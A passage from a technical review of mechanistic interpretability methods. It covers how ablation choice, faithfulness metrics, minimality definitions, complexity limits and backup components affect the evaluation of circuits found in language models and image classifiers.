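The same applies to IOI. A circuit that passes under mean ablation can leave out whatever makes the model produce a name, because the average preserves that information, but a circuit that passes under zero ablation has to include it. Neither circuit is wrong, because the two ablations measure different things. Researchers therefore need to report the ablation with the score, and comparing two circuits edge by edge can mislead if they were found using different ablations.

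This defence does not cover every change in the scores. The IOI score also changed with the number of prompts averaged and with whether the division came before or after the averaging, and neither choice is part of any hypothesis about the model.

### How ablation changes what the circuit computes

Fixing the ablation in advance makes scores comparable, but the retained components still receive unusual inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues call this context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026). Suppose a component passes on a signal only when its inputs add up to more than 5. In the intact model, it receives 4 from a head in the circuit and 2 from an MLP block outside the circuit, whose output is the same on every prompt. Zero-ablating the MLP block leaves the component with 4, so it passes on nothing. The circuit fails even though it contains every component whose output varies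 with the prompt. A circuit that depends less on outside signals could score higher, even if it reproduces the model less well under other conditions.

Geng's team looked for such cases by comparing pairs of circuits with two measures:

F(S) = −(average KL divergence of circuit S from the full model)

Q(S) = share of answers on which circuit S agrees with the full model

F is the faithfulness score, calculated on 100 prompts under resampling, mean or zero ablation. Q is calculated on 100 other prompts, always under resampling, with three different replacement prompts for each prompt. The two circuits in a pair are the same size, so neither gains an advantage by keeping more of the model. A misranking is a pair in which one circuit has the higher Q and the other has the higher F.

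The experiments covered 14 tasks. Ten came from InterpBench, the set of small transformers with known circuits. The other four were IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym (predicting the letters of an acronym), whose circuits researchers had found in ordinary trained models. For Greater-Than, Q is the share of predicted years later than the starting year, so it measures correct answers rather than agreement with the model.

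In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues altered each reference circuit without any search, by swapping some of its components, from a single one up to 75%, for components outside it. They made 30 random versions for each number of swaps and compared the altered circuits with each other. The table gives the share of pairs that the faithfulness score misranked and, in brackets, the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing the higher-scoring circuit in those pairs.

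| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On Greater-Than, the faithfulness score under zero ablation performed slightly worse than chance. Replacing half of the published circuit's 235 edges lowered the share of correct answers from 99.7% to an average of 55.7%, yet 26 of the 30 circuits damaged this way had higher faithfulness scores than the published one.

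Zero ablation can rank circuits more accurately than mean ablation. When Geng's team compared the published IOI circuit with altered versions of it, the score misranked 33.9% of pairs under mean ablation and only 3.9% under zero ablation. Changing the output measure from KL divergence to the logit difference raised the misranking rate from 19.5% to 79% for pairs of altered IOI circuits under zero ablation.

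The second experiment used circuits that search methods had actually produced. The four methods were EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over the edges. Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times per task and compared circuits from the same method. These are the results for the four ordinary models, in the same format:

| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
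| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Under resampling, the score therefore misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs. A better search method would not fix this, because the circuit with the higher Q was already among the candidates.

### How much of this is disagreement between measures?

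Q is also measured on an ablated model. Testing a circuit on its own requires replacing its normal context, so no experiment can show how it behaves alone in that context. Resampling distorts the context for both F and Q, so a misranking under resampling shows that KL divergence and answer agreement rank two circuits differently.

Two faithfulness metrics can easily rank the same circuits differently. Suppose the full model gives Mary a probability of 0.51 and John 0.49. The first circuit gives Mary 0.49 and John 0.51. Its KL divergence from the full model is 0.0008, but its top answer differs from the model's. The second circuit gives Mary 0.95 and John 0.05. Its top answer matches the model's, but its KL divergence is 0.80, a thousand times larger. KL divergence ranks the first circuit higher, and answer agreement ranks the second higher. Someone who wants to explain the model's uncertainty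 would have good reason to choose the first circuit.

Many of the differences in Q are also small. Among the misranked pairs of search outputs for the four ordinary models under resampling, the median loss was 0.67 percentage points. For a task with one answer per prompt, that is 2 of the 300 answers from 100 prompts with three replacements each. Only 36 of the 959 misrankings involved a loss of 5 points or more. Because F and Q come from different prompts, two nearly equal circuits can also swap places by chance. The rates of 13.2% to 24.4% are therefore weak evidence that choosing circuits by faithfulness under resampling leads researchers to a substantially worse circuit.

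The evidence against zero ablation is stronger, because the InterpBench models have known circuits, which allow a check that does not depend on Q. On one InterpBench task, an altered circuit scored higher than the known one in 129 of 180 comparisons under zero ablation, but in only 2 of 180 under resampling.

To test whether context distortion causes misrankings, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits. Each pair had a difference in Q of at least 0.5 points, and the score had misranked it on both sets of prompts. The researchers then gave both circuits some of the signals that their components would have received in the intact model:

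1. Group the ablated edges by the component that receives them.
2. Choose some of the groups at random and restore their intact signals in both circuits.
3. Check whether the circuit with the higher original Q now has the higher F.
4. If it does, repeat the check on the other set of prompts.

They tried ten random choices at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. At least one choice corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts in 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically a single receiving component and 17 edges.

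These results show that a few outside signals can decide which circuit scores higher. They are weaker evidence that distortion caused the original errors, because each case allowed up to 50 attempts. If a random restoration reversed a ranking one time in ten, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 65% of the time. Repeating the check on new prompts rules out reversals that depend on particular wording, but a restoration that reverses the order for reasons unrelated to distortion may do so on the new prompts too. Geng's team ran no matched random controls and did not measure how often the same procedure would reverse a correct ranking. The restored signals may also contain information that the circuit could not have computed itself, so the researchers present restoration as a diagnosis, not as a better score.

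### Scoring edges or whole components

A score can also be measured on a larger circuit than the published diagram shows. Makou and colleagues distinguish two ways to test a circuit made of edges. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected. If the search selected any edge leaving a component, source-level evaluation keeps all the edges leaving that component.

The two can differ greatly. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges: 37 to each of the 11 later layers, one to the MLP block in its own layer and one to the output. If a search selects one of these edges, source-level evaluation keeps all 409.

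In an experiment on common and rare words, Makou's team used ACDC to find circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models. Source-level evaluation raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The typical gap was smaller, but Makou and colleagues report that most circuit studies evaluate circuits this way, keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected components.

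Geng and colleagues ran into the same difference when they prepared the InterpBench circuits. InterpBench tests its known circuits by keeping whole components, so copying only the edges in its diagrams could leave out signals that those tests preserve. To reproduce the original behaviour, they had to keep every outgoing edge of each component, which expanded one circuit from 30 edges to 587.

Keeping extra edges doesn't always raise the score. Miller's team found that node ablation gave the IOI circuit a lower score than edge ablation, even though node ablation keeps more edges. Edges can carry signals against the right answer as well as for it, and Miller's team measured logit differences, whereas Makou's team measured accuracy. The safest rule is to test a circuit at the level at which its discoverers describe it, as Miller's team recommends. A claim about edges requires edge ablation,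 and a claim about particular token positions requires ablating the same components at other positions.

This rule can sharply lower a published circuit's score. When Geng's team tested the 24-edge Docstring circuit under resampling, it matched the full model on only 34% of answers. The published IOI circuit, with 963 edges, matched on 99%.

### Hypothesis tests of circuits

Ablating everything outside a circuit is only one of the four tests that Miller's team set out, and a low loss does not show that the model needs the circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the wider claim into statistical tests of three criteria:

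- Preservation: the circuit performs the task as well as the full model does.
- Localisation: removing the circuit takes away the model's ability to perform the task.
- Minimality: the circuit contains no unnecessary edges.

They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. The synthetic circuits, which programmers built into a model, fit the criteria well. The circuits that researchers discovered in trained transformers met them only to varying degrees. Makou and colleagues conclude from this and similar work that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

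A circuit can pass a removal test and still be a poor explanation. Makou's team found that ablating the edges of any circuit they used to choose ACDC's threshold reduced accuracy on the copying task to 0%. But in the smallest model, the circuit contained 32.9% of all edges. Removing a random third of a small model's edges might also leave it unable to copy, so a removal test is informative only when compared with removing random sets of edges of the same size.

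### Averages and single prompts

The tests so far mostly average over prompts, and an average can hide large errors that cancel out. Suppose the full model's logit difference is the same on every prompt, and a circuit recovers 0% of it on half the prompts and 200% on the other half. The circuit's average score is then 100%.

Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness scores varied widely across prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They argue that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts as well as a good average score.

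In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring under resampling and looked for the inputs on which each circuit's output had the highest KL divergence from the full model's. The IOI and Docstring circuits failed to match the model even on ordinary inputs from their own tasks. Someone who wants to use a circuit to predict a model's behaviour in a rare but important case would learn little from its average score.

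Wu and colleagues argue that the most extreme scores are largely harmless. They measure unfaithfulness, the distance between the normalised faithfulness score and 1:

U = |D(C) − D(G)| / |D(G)|

D(C) is the change in the circuit's output between the corrupted and clean prompts, and D(G) is the change in the full model's. If the full model hardly responds to the difference between the prompts, the denominator is close to zero and even a small error produces a huge U. Here is an invented example in which D is a difference in probability:

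| | Strong response | Weak response |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, D(G) | 0.80 | 0.005 |
| Circuit, D(C) | 0.70 | 0.055 |
| Gap between them | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Unfaithfulness, U | 0.125 | 10 |

The circuit is closer to the model on the prompt with the weak response, but its unfaithfulness there is 80 times higher.

Wu's team found this pattern in real circuits. In GPT-2 small, they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement task, so the circuits did not have to compromise between prompts. Most had low unfaithfulness, but the circuit found for one prompt had a U of about 20. For the same prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had a U of 0.27, and some larger circuits reached about 80. Across prompts, U tended to be highest where the full model's response was weakest, while the plain gap |D(C) − D(G)| tended to grow with the model's response. The team checked these trends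 on IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and a Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

Division by a small number is only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues also found that when the model responds weakly, the contributions of the most important edges shrink much more than those of the minor ones, which they call selective contribution scaling. For example, 10 main edges might contribute 0.07 each on a strong prompt, and 100 minor edges 0.001 each. A circuit of the 10 main edges then covers 0.70 of the total 0.80, or 88%. On a weak prompt, the main edges might contribute 0.01 each and the minor ones 0.0008 each. The same circuit now covers 0.10 of 0.18, or 56%. The lower score reflects a real drop in the circuit's share of the model's response, although the total response is also smaller.

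Wu's team therefore recommends that average scores give less weight to prompts on which the model responds weakly. Dividing one average by another, as Wang and colleagues did, already does this to some extent, because a prompt with a tiny logit difference adds little to the full model's average.

The argument does not explain all of the variation, however. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found failures using KL divergence, which has no such denominator, so a weak response cannot inflate them in the same way. Miller's team also saw large differences between prompts in the Docstring circuit when they measured only the probability of the right answer, which involves no division. Reporting the gap for each prompt before division, alongside the average, would separate these failures from the ones that division creates.

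## What "minimal" means, and why the smallest circuit is out of reach

The full model always gets a perfect faithfulness score, because with nothing ablated it matches itself. A high score is therefore informative only if the circuit is also small, so most researchers require it to be minimal, though they use that word in several senses. The weakest definition is easy to satisfy but allows a circuit to be full of unnecessary parts. Under the strongest, a minimal circuit is the smallest faithful circuit in the whole model, and no known method can reliably find it in a large model.

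### Four definitions

Suppose a hypothetical model's output is the sum of three components, A = +2, B = +3 and N = −3, so its full output is 2. Ablating a component sets it to zero, and a circuit counts as faithful if its output is within 0.5 of 2.

| Removed | Output | Distance from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | −1 | 3 |
| N | 5 | 3 |
| B and N | 2 | 0 |

No component can be removed on its own, so a search that tests removals one at a time, as ACDC does, keeps all three. But B and N cancel each other out, and A alone gives exactly the right output. Changing the order of removals or making a second pass doesn't help, because removing any one component still fails the test.

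*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that one-at-a-time pruning can get stuck this way in infinitely many networks. In one family of examples, a single hidden unit produces the right output by itself, and the other units come in pairs that cancel. One-at-a-time pruning keeps every pair, however many there are, so there is no limit to how much larger the pruned circuit can be than the smallest one.

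To see how the definitions differ, add three more components to the invented model: M = −1, P = +1 and Z = 0. The full output is still 2. Hadad and his co-authors distinguish four definitions, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Definition | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component cannot go | A, B, N, Z |
| Locally minimal | No single component can go | A, B, N |
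| Subset-minimal | No component or group of components can go | B, M |
| Smallest (cardinally minimal) | No faithful circuit in the model has fewer components | A |

The quasi-minimal example includes Z, which does nothing. B and M together output 3 − 1 = 2. Removing M changes the output to 3, removing B changes it to −1, and removing both changes it to 0. The circuit of B and M therefore cannot shrink, but it is still twice the size of the smallest one.

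The stronger definitions also require more tests. Binary search is enough to find a quasi-minimal circuit. The experimenter puts the components in some order and removes the first half, then removes more if the circuit is still faithful or puts some back if it isn't, until reaching a point where removing one more component breaks the circuit. For the 1,592,881 edges counted earlier for an 8-billion-parameter model, this takes about 21 tests, but the result may be nearly the whole model. One pass of pruning edges one at a time takes 1.6 million tests. Repeating the passes until no single edge can be removed, which guarantees a locally minimal circuit, can take up to 1.3 trillion.

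Wang and colleagues used a different criterion for the IOI circuit. For every component v in the circuit C, there must be some set K of other circuit components for which this difference is large:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

F is the average logit difference, and the backslash means "without". Removing v must matter once the components in K are removed. K can be empty, but allowing a non-empty K lets backup heads count. Removing a backup name mover has little effect while the main name movers are working, but much more once they are removed as part of K. A locally minimal circuit could leave that backup out. But the criterion doesn't detect cancellation. In the three-component example, A, B and N all pass with K empty, because removing any of them changes the output by at least 2.

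### What complexity theory rules out

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard it is to search for circuits in the worst case. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as the components, and required a circuit to reproduce the network's output exactly.

The basic problem is to find a circuit within a given size limit that produces the same output as the full network on one input when all other neurons are set to zero. This problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is quick, but no known algorithm can always find one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Requiring the circuit to match the network on every possible input makes the problem harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete), because checking even one proposed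 circuit then means ruling out a mismatch on every input.

The same paper classifies many related problems, including these:

| Problem | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
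| Find a small set whose patched activations produce a target output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Polynomial time | Open |

"NP-hard" means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

Finding a sufficient circuit remains intractable even when the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights, and even when the circuit itself is small. Trying every set of k neurons out of n takes about nᵏ tests, and 1,000 neurons contain about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of 10. Adolfi and colleagues show that the problem is W[1]-hard, which makes it very unlikely that any algorithm's running time could grow steeply only with k and modestly with n.

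Settling for nearly the smallest circuit doesn't help much either. The results rule out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit. They also rule out efficient algorithms that can come within any chosen percentage of the smallest size, taking longer for smaller percentages, and three kinds of probabilistic algorithm, such as one that gives the right answer with high probability. Ruling out arbitrarily close answers does not by itself rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

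Quasi-minimal circuits are the exception, at least for a single input. Adolfi's team argues that this partly explains ACDC's mixed record. Because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, but these can contain many unnecessary parts.

### What worst-case hardness means for trained networks

Under standard assumptions, these results rule out an efficient algorithm that succeeds on every network, but they do not show that GPT-2 small is one of the hard cases. The proofs mostly construct networks that encode known hard problems, and trained networks may be easier to search. Complexity results also describe how computation grows with network size, so they do not give the amount needed for any one model.

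The problems also differ from the ones circuit researchers usually try to solve. They require an exact match, so a circuit with 85% faithfulness would fail, and Adolfi's team leaves approximate outputs to future work. The results apply to neurons in an MLP, so they carry over to neuron-level searches in transformers, which contain MLPs. They do not directly cover graphs whose nodes are attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

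Some NP-complete problems have good practical solvers. The best known is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The circuit problem for one input can be translated efficiently into satisfiability, so those solvers might help with it. The version for all inputs has no efficient translation into satisfiability, unless standard assumptions about complexity are wrong.

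*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) asks a related question: which inputs can be removed from a system without changing its decisions? Checking even one removal is intractable in general, but known structure can help. Simas solved the problem for a classifier of handwritten digits that reads 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. The classifier is a decision tree, so its branches divide the 4.3 billion possible inputs into groups that a program can compare directly. The smallest sufficient set depended on which inputs it had to cover. Eleven blocks preserved every decision on 510 held-out inputs, but covering all possible inputs took 15.

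Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure of this kind, but they think the evidence so far suggests that they don't. Most of that evidence comes from experiments in which existing search methods found unfaithful or oversized circuits. It is indirect, because a poor search method can also fail on an easy problem.

### Proofs that cover a whole region of inputs

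Hadad's team tried to prove minimality for actual trained networks. They used a verifier, a program that can prove a statement about every input in a continuous region without testing the inputs one by one. They asked for two guarantees:

- **Input robustness:** the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's for every input within a set distance of a real one.
- **Patching robustness:** the circuit's output stays within δ for any values that the ablated components could take together on inputs from a chosen region.

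To check input robustness, the researchers place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input. The verifier then calculates a bound on the difference between their outputs.

They tested this on image classifiers for digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images (TaxiNet). The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters, which detect small patterns in an image, for the others. They ran the same one-at-a-time pruning twice, accepting each removal either after testing sampled inputs or after a proof:

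| Dataset | Average size, samples | Average size, proof | Sample-based circuits that held across the region | Time, samples | Time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

Most circuits that passed on samples failed at some point near those samples. Guaranteeing that a circuit would not fail nearby required only about one to three more components on average, but the search took thousands of times longer.

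A single pass of one-at-a-time pruning always ends in a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is monotone, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. With a monotone test, if removing a component makes the circuit unfaithful early in the pass, removing it later from a smaller circuit would too. The test in the three-component example is not monotone, because A alone passes but A and B together output 5 and fail, so this guarantee does not apply.

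Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both guarantees at once makes the test monotone if the patching region includes the input region and any values that components can take separately can also occur together. Adding a component to the circuit then replaces "any possible value" with that component's value on the actual input, which the guarantee already covered.

In the three-component example, suppose B can be anything from 0 to 3 and N anything from −3 to 0, independently. A alone could then produce anything from −1 to 5, so it fails the stricter test. A alone was the smaller circuit that pruning missed before, so pruning no longer misses one. But if B and N always cancel, they cannot vary independently, so the second condition fails and the proof does not apply.

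Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. To look for the smallest, Hadad's team uses blocking sets, which are groups of components that no faithful circuit can do without entirely. Suppose that removing P breaks the network, and so does removing Q and R together. With a monotone test, every faithful circuit must contain P and at least one of Q and R. The algorithm works like this:

1. Find the blocking sets with one component, then those with two, and so on up to a chosen limit.
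2. Find the smallest collection of components that includes at least one from every blocking set. This is called a minimum hitting set, and here it is P with either Q or R.
3. Test whether that collection is a faithful circuit. If it is, no smaller one exists.
4. If it is not, its size is still a lower bound, and the search continues with larger blocking sets.

Finding a minimum hitting set is itself NP-complete, but existing solvers can often do it. The experiments used blocking sets of up to three components. In some runs, ordinary pruning found a circuit whose size equaled the lower bound, which proves that no smaller circuit would pass.

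This approach has not been applied to language models because current verifiers cannot handle them. Verifiers work best on networks built from piecewise-linear functions, whereas attention multiplies activations together and applies exponentials to them. Hadad and colleagues report that verifiers can handle some networks with millions of parameters but that transformers remain a major challenge. There would also be too many checks to run. If each took one minute, a single pruning pass over 1.6 million edges would take three years, and testing every group of three edges would require about 670 quadrillion checks.

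A guarantee over a region would also be harder to interpret for text than for images, because slightly changing a token's embedding usually produces a vector that corresponds to no token, whereas an image with slightly changed pixels is still an image.

### Testing every subset of 12 neurons

An experimenter can test every subset of a small enough group of components. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) did this for groups of 12 MLP neurons, which have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets. Each extra component doubles the number, so the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million.

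One experiment used questions that take two steps to answer. For example, the model has to get from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first-step question (in this example, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Yavuz then checked whether the first token of the intermediate answer, Simba, now had a higher logit than the first token of the final answer, Scar.

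| Model | Questions | Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest set that flips the answer | Questions with non-overlapping sets that each flip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 neurons, median 4 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 neurons, median 2 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 neurons, median 2 | 7 |

Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. Patching the 12 chosen neurons flipped the answer on 28 questions, but it was rarely necessary to patch all 12. On 17 of those questions, either of two sets with no neurons in common was enough to flip the answer. Reporting only one set as the cause would miss the other.

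Non-overlapping sets were more common when the right answer led by a smaller margin. They appeared for 13 of the 15 questions with a lead of less than 4 logits, and for 4 of the 13 others. Yavuz treats this as exploratory, having chosen the cut-off after seeing some of the results.

These sets are the smallest only within the chosen 12. Each model has more than 100,000 MLP neurons, so a smaller set could exist elsewhere. Changing the neurons in a set is enough to disrupt an answer, but this doesn't show that the set is enough to produce it. Copying in the neurons' activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the right answer's lead, so part of the effect did not depend on information about Simba. Yavuz identified the non-overlapping sets from logits and did not check what text the model would generate.

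Another experiment shows how a group can look important without carrying any visible information about the question. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and picked 12 neurons by how much zero-ablating them affected the answer. The group passed several common checks:

- Zero-ablating it reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while ablating random neurons had almost no effect.
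- The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to the effect of the group.
- The group had similar effects on rephrased questions, and it reduced the lead by 24% on ten new ones.

But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, even when the other question had a different correct letter. The activations hardly varied between questions, with a typical neuron's activation being about 2.5 in magnitude and differing from its average by only 0.12. Zero ablation removed a nearly constant signal that the model depended on, and Yavuz found no evidence that this signal contained information about the particular question.

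Minimality therefore depends on the ablation method, just as faithfulness does. A circuit for these questions might need some of the neurons under zero ablation but none under resampling.

### The size of circuits in larger models

In models with several billion parameters, researchers rank the edges and keep adding them until the circuit is faithful enough. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* for animacy, the distinction between living agents and inanimate things. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". They scored each model by subtracting its average logit for about 450 nouns for inanimate things from its average logit for about 450 nouns for people. They ranked edges with EAP-IG and used the first circuit size they tested that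 reached 85% faithfulness.

| Model | Connections between components | Underlying edges | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 3,188 | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 42,230 | 92% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 12,570 | 88% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 28,099 | 86% |

Each head has separate underlying edges for its query, key and value inputs, and a connection combines them. Qwen's circuit contained 1.74% of the model's connections, and the other circuits contained 7% to 13%.

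Ablating only the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced faithfulness to below 6% in every model. No other set of 20 that Punzo and colleagues tried reduced it nearly as much. But a set that breaks the behaviour when removed can be far too small to produce it alone. The 20 connections resemble a blocking set in the hitting-set algorithm, which shows only that a faithful circuit needs at least one of them.

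Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, found even larger differences between behaviours within one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They studied refusal of harmful requests and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For refusal, the corrupted run removed a direction in the model's activations that earlier work had linked to refusing. For sycophancy, the clean and corrupted runs used instructions that encouraged or discouraged it. By the edge-count formula, this model has 935,747 edges. The shares below are fractions of that total, for circuits that run from input to output.

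| Behaviour | Edges | Share of all edges | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 21,605 | 2.3% | 86.5% |
| Sycophancy | 9,776 | 1.0% | 16.9% |
| Sycophancy | 99,979 | 10.7% | 76.8% |

Even with almost 100,000 edges, the sycophancy circuit fell short of the researchers' 85% threshold. A circuit for a narrower target can be much smaller. For refusal, 699 edges recovered 98.8% of the signal along the refusal direction at layer 15, but that circuit stops partway through the model and does not produce an answer. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu warn against comparing edge counts when the graphs or targets differ. For example, Bhaskar and colleagues' circuits for logical expressions needed only about 1,500 edges in a 13-billion-parameter model, but that task is much more restricted than free conversation.

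The refusal results also show that a ranked search can miss smaller circuits. When the researchers searched separately before and after layer 15 and joined the results, they reached 85.6% faithfulness with 10,699 edges, about half as many as the direct search needed. In the direct search, adding edges sometimes lowered faithfulness, which fell from 74.4% with the top 8,699 edges to 71.1% with the top 10,699. When faithfulness is not monotone, as here, pruning edges one at a time is not guaranteed to reach even a subset-minimal circuit.

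The sizes of the circuits that reached 85% are only upper limits on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. Punzo and colleagues tested only about 20 sizes above 300 connections, so a smaller circuit between two tested sizes might also have reached 85%, and a different ranking might have needed even fewer connections.

Such circuits can be large even when they contain only a small percentage of a model's edges. In a model with the shape of Llama-3.1 8B, 5% of the edges is about 80,000, or about 40,000 if each shared key and value input counts once. At one minute per edge, a person would need about 33 forty-hour weeks to go through 80,000 edges.

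## Backup components and the demand for completeness

Pruning removes any component whose loss leaves the output almost unchanged. Some of these components do nothing for the task, but others are backups that matter only when another component fails. A complete circuit has to include the backups too.

Wang and colleagues test completeness by removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two should respond alike. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, write the incompleteness for a set K of the circuit's components as

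D(C \ K, G \ K)

where D is a distance between two outputs, such as the KL divergence. The distance should be small for every possible K. If K is empty, this is the ordinary faithfulness test, so a complete circuit is also faithful.

### Why a spare part fails the minimality test

Suppose a component receives signals from two parts, A and B. In the table below, 1 means a part has its clean value and 0 means it has its corrupted value. The last three columns give the component's output if it needs at least one clean part, needs both to be clean, or adds their values.

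| A | B | A or B | A and B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy example of an "A or B" circuit, noising one component in the clean run doesn't change the output, while denoising one component in the corrupted run restores it.

A circuit that contains only A is therefore faithful, and if a circuit may contain nothing unnecessary, it has to leave out B. But when A is removed from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit's output falls to 0, while the model's stays at 1 because it still has B. A complete circuit has to include both A and B. Wang and colleagues' version of minimality avoids this conflict because it allows a circuit to include backups.

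This conflict does not arise in the other two columns. Under "A and B", losing either part breaks the output, so a faithful circuit has to keep both. In a sum, losing either part halves the output.

A circuit usually has too many subsets K to test them all, so researchers sample them, and the results vary from sample to sample. Chen and colleagues drew 30 sets of two to five nodes for each of the circuits found in five runs of ACDC. The average incompleteness was 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

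They prefer to remove the whole circuit from the model and measure the damage, D(G \ C, G). This measure needs no sampling, and its standard deviation for the same method was 0.13. It also tests something different, because a circuit that contains only one part of an AND gate gets a perfect score. Removing that part breaks the gate, even though the circuit could not run the gate by itself. A circuit that does well on this measure therefore still needs a separate faithfulness test.

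### Telling AND, OR and ADDER gates apart

Because noising misses spares and denoising misses parts that only work together, running both can reveal which kind of gate an edge belongs to. Chen and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Search for a circuit with noising, which finds the edges of AND gates and of sums, which they call ADDER gates.
2. Search for a circuit of about the same size with denoising, which finds the edges of OR and ADDER gates.
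3. Label an edge AND if it appears only in the first circuit, OR if it appears only in the second, and ADDER if it appears in both.

The combination at most doubles the computation. ACDC adds the two changes in KL divergence and compares the total with its threshold. EAP adds two gradient estimates, one from the clean run and one from the corrupted run. Edge Pruning learns two sets of masks separately and averages them.

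Under noising alone, ACDC usually keeps only one edge of an OR gate. Edge Pruning does too, because its size penalty removes the rest. EAP misses the whole gate because it scores each edge while the others are intact.

To check their labels on IOI in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges into the same component and measured how much of that component's effect on the output remained. These are the effects for two-edge gates, in KL divergence:

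| Gate | Both edges kept | One edge kept | Neither kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

The results of removing one edge partly follow from the labelling, because a noising search selects edges by how much removing each one alone matters. Removing the second edge is a more independent check, and the OR gates then lose everything they had kept after the first removal.

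The labels also fit the known roles of the IOI heads. Edges into an AND gate mostly came from different classes of head. For example, an induction head needed both a duplicate token head and a previous token head. Edges into an OR gate came almost entirely from the same class, such as when several induction heads fed one S-inhibition head.

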